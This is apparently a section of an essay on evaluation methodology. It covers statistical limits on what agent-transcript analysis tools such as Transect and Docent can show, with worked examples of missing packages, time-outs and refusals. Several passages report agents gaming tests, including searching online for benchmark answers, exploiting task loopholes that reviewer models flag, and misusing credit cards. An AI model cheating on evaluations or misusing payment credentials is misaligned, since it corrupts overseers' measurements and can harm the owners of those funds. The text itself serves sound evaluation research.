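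A table with many rows can make a small study look large. If Transect processed all 800 runs in the tampering example, at 100 turns per run, its table of turns would have 80,000 rows, but the comparison would still depend on 40 tasks. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that Transect "does not make sparse observations statistically sufficient". They leave uncertainty and study design to other methods, such as the hierarchical models in HiBayES and the stopping rules in optstop.

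### Faults in the setup and estimates of a rate

A single transcript can prove that a package is missing or that a task has a loophole. Estimating how often a problem occurs requires a sample of transcripts, and measuring its effect on the score usually requires an experiment.

Docent's best-known repair was to InterCode, a benchmark of interactive coding tasks. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Docent to discover that agents were calling packages that weren't installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%. Anyone can confirm that a package is missing by trying to load it, and the repair was worth making however many attempts were run. The 9.4-point gain, though, is an estimate. It would be only 1.5 standard errors with 100 independent attempts before the repair and 100 after it, and 3.4 with 500 of each.

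Docent also helped explain why a newer coding model scored lower than an older one. 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a partner page about the lab, reports that GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex, and the system prompt never mentioned a time limit. Transluce concludes that time-outs caused the lower score.

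The difference in time-outs is probably real. If each model attempted the benchmark's 89 tasks five times and the runs were independent, the 20-point gap would be more than six standard errors. The 6.5-point gap in scores would be only about two, assuming success rates near 50%. But the time-out rates alone don't prove that time-outs caused the lower score. GPT-5.1 Codex had 20 more time-outs per 100 runs, which would explain the whole gap in scores if about a third of those runs would have succeeded with more time. If most of them were stuck, more time would have made little difference. Running both models again with a longer limit would show whether time-outs caused the gap in scores.

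The way the analysis selected tasks also calls for caution. In its published prompt, Transluce told the agent to identify tasks on which GPT-5.1 Codex did worse on average, then compare its failed runs with GPT-5 Codex's successful ones. Suppose two identical models each attempt 89 tasks five times, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt. Each model would do worse than the other on about 34 tasks by chance, and an agent that read those runs could easily come up with explanations for the difference. If the time-out figures cover all the runs, they are more convincing than such explanations because they don't depend on which tasks were selected.

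Terminal-Bench has since largely removed the problem. Version 4.0 gives every task an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models now rarely or never reach. The benchmark had other faults too. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (*Benchmarks as Software*). Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed the ranking. Faults that affect all models about equally mostly distort their scores, but a time limit that affects one model more than another can also distort the comparison between them.

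In the AI Security Institute's 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts, one agent refused in about 71 of its 710 attempts, or 10%. The margin of error is about 2 points either way if the runs are independent, but it would be 7 points if every run of a task had the same outcome. Refusals could have lowered this agent's score by about 10 points at most, and probably lowered it by less, because the agent might have failed some of those tasks anyway. The evaluator could rerun the refused tasks to find out, as Dubois and colleagues suggest.

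By contrast, the most striking findings from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs, such as agents searching for the benchmark online and misusing credit cards, are individual examples. They show that some scores may be wrong, but not whether this happens in 0.1% of runs or 5%.

CAISI's search for cheating could be used both to fix loopholes and to estimate how often models cheat. People can inspect the flagged transcripts, identify the loophole and close it by changing the task or restricting the agent's tools. A few false alarms do little harm here. The estimated rate is less reliable because it depends on the cut-off, an average rating of at least 5 from the three reviewing models. A transcript rated 10, 3 and 2 would be flagged, but one rated 7, 4 and 3 would not. Before comparing models' cheating rates, people should check a random sample of each model's transcripts from both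 sides of the cut-off.

### One run in detail

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated Transect on the research run that generated almost 13 million tokens. An agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had to develop a way to detect when changes in incoming data would harm a classifier, then write a conference paper about it. The agent launched sub-agents 79 times and received 57 messages from a human operator. It spent much of the early part of the run sorting out permissions and tools with the operator's help. The evaluators could test the effect of this setup work by granting the permissions in advance.

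Transect attributed 14.5 million tokens of new work to the run's activities, counting both new input and generated text. About 74% of these tokens went to writing and reviewing the paper, and only about 22,000 went to developing ideas for a solution. A separate classification labelled two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. Pilditch and colleagues don't take this as proof that the agent rarely formed hypotheses, because the scanner assigned one main label to each output and may have missed hypotheses that came up during other work.

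Pilditch and colleagues also counted how often a new phase of work began soon after a message from the operator. This happened within three steps for 18 of the 57 messages. If the changes between the run's 129 phases had been spread at random, it would have happened for about 30. Many of the messages came during the long opening stretch of setup work, which may explain the shortfall. They rightly say that their counts don't show an effect.

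All these figures come from one attempt at one task, so they can't show whether Claude Opus 4.7 usually puts so little effort into ideas.

### Reproducing an analysis that a model wrote

An evaluator can reload a stored Transect scan and rebuild its tables without calling a language model. This checks the processing but not the labels, because it reuses the stored judgements. Rerunning the judge may produce different labels. In the research run, Claude Opus 4.7 classified every output five times, and all five labels matched for 82% of outputs. Labels for reflecting and for interpreting evidence were less stable than the others.

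Cached results can make repeated runs look more consistent than they are. Docent reuses the result of any step whose inputs and settings haven't changed, and Transect can reuse a judge's earlier responses even in a new scan. Pilditch and colleagues recommend starting each repeat with an empty cache when measuring how much Transect's labels vary. They also recommend keeping the source transcripts, the selection of runs, the vocabulary, the judge settings and the software and model versions. If a provider withdraws the judge model, nobody can repeat the judgements exactly, but others can still examine the stored ones.

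When a coding agent writes the analysis, its choice of method is another source of variation. Two agents given the same question may select different runs, write different rubrics and name different causes. Saving the first agent's script lets others repeat its analysis, but it doesn't show whether another reasonable analysis would reach the same conclusion. To check this, the evaluator could give a second agent the question and transcripts, but not the first agent's plan or report. If the first agent attributes failures to time-outs and the second attributes them to missing packages, the evaluator should test both explanations by changing the setup and rerunning the tasks.
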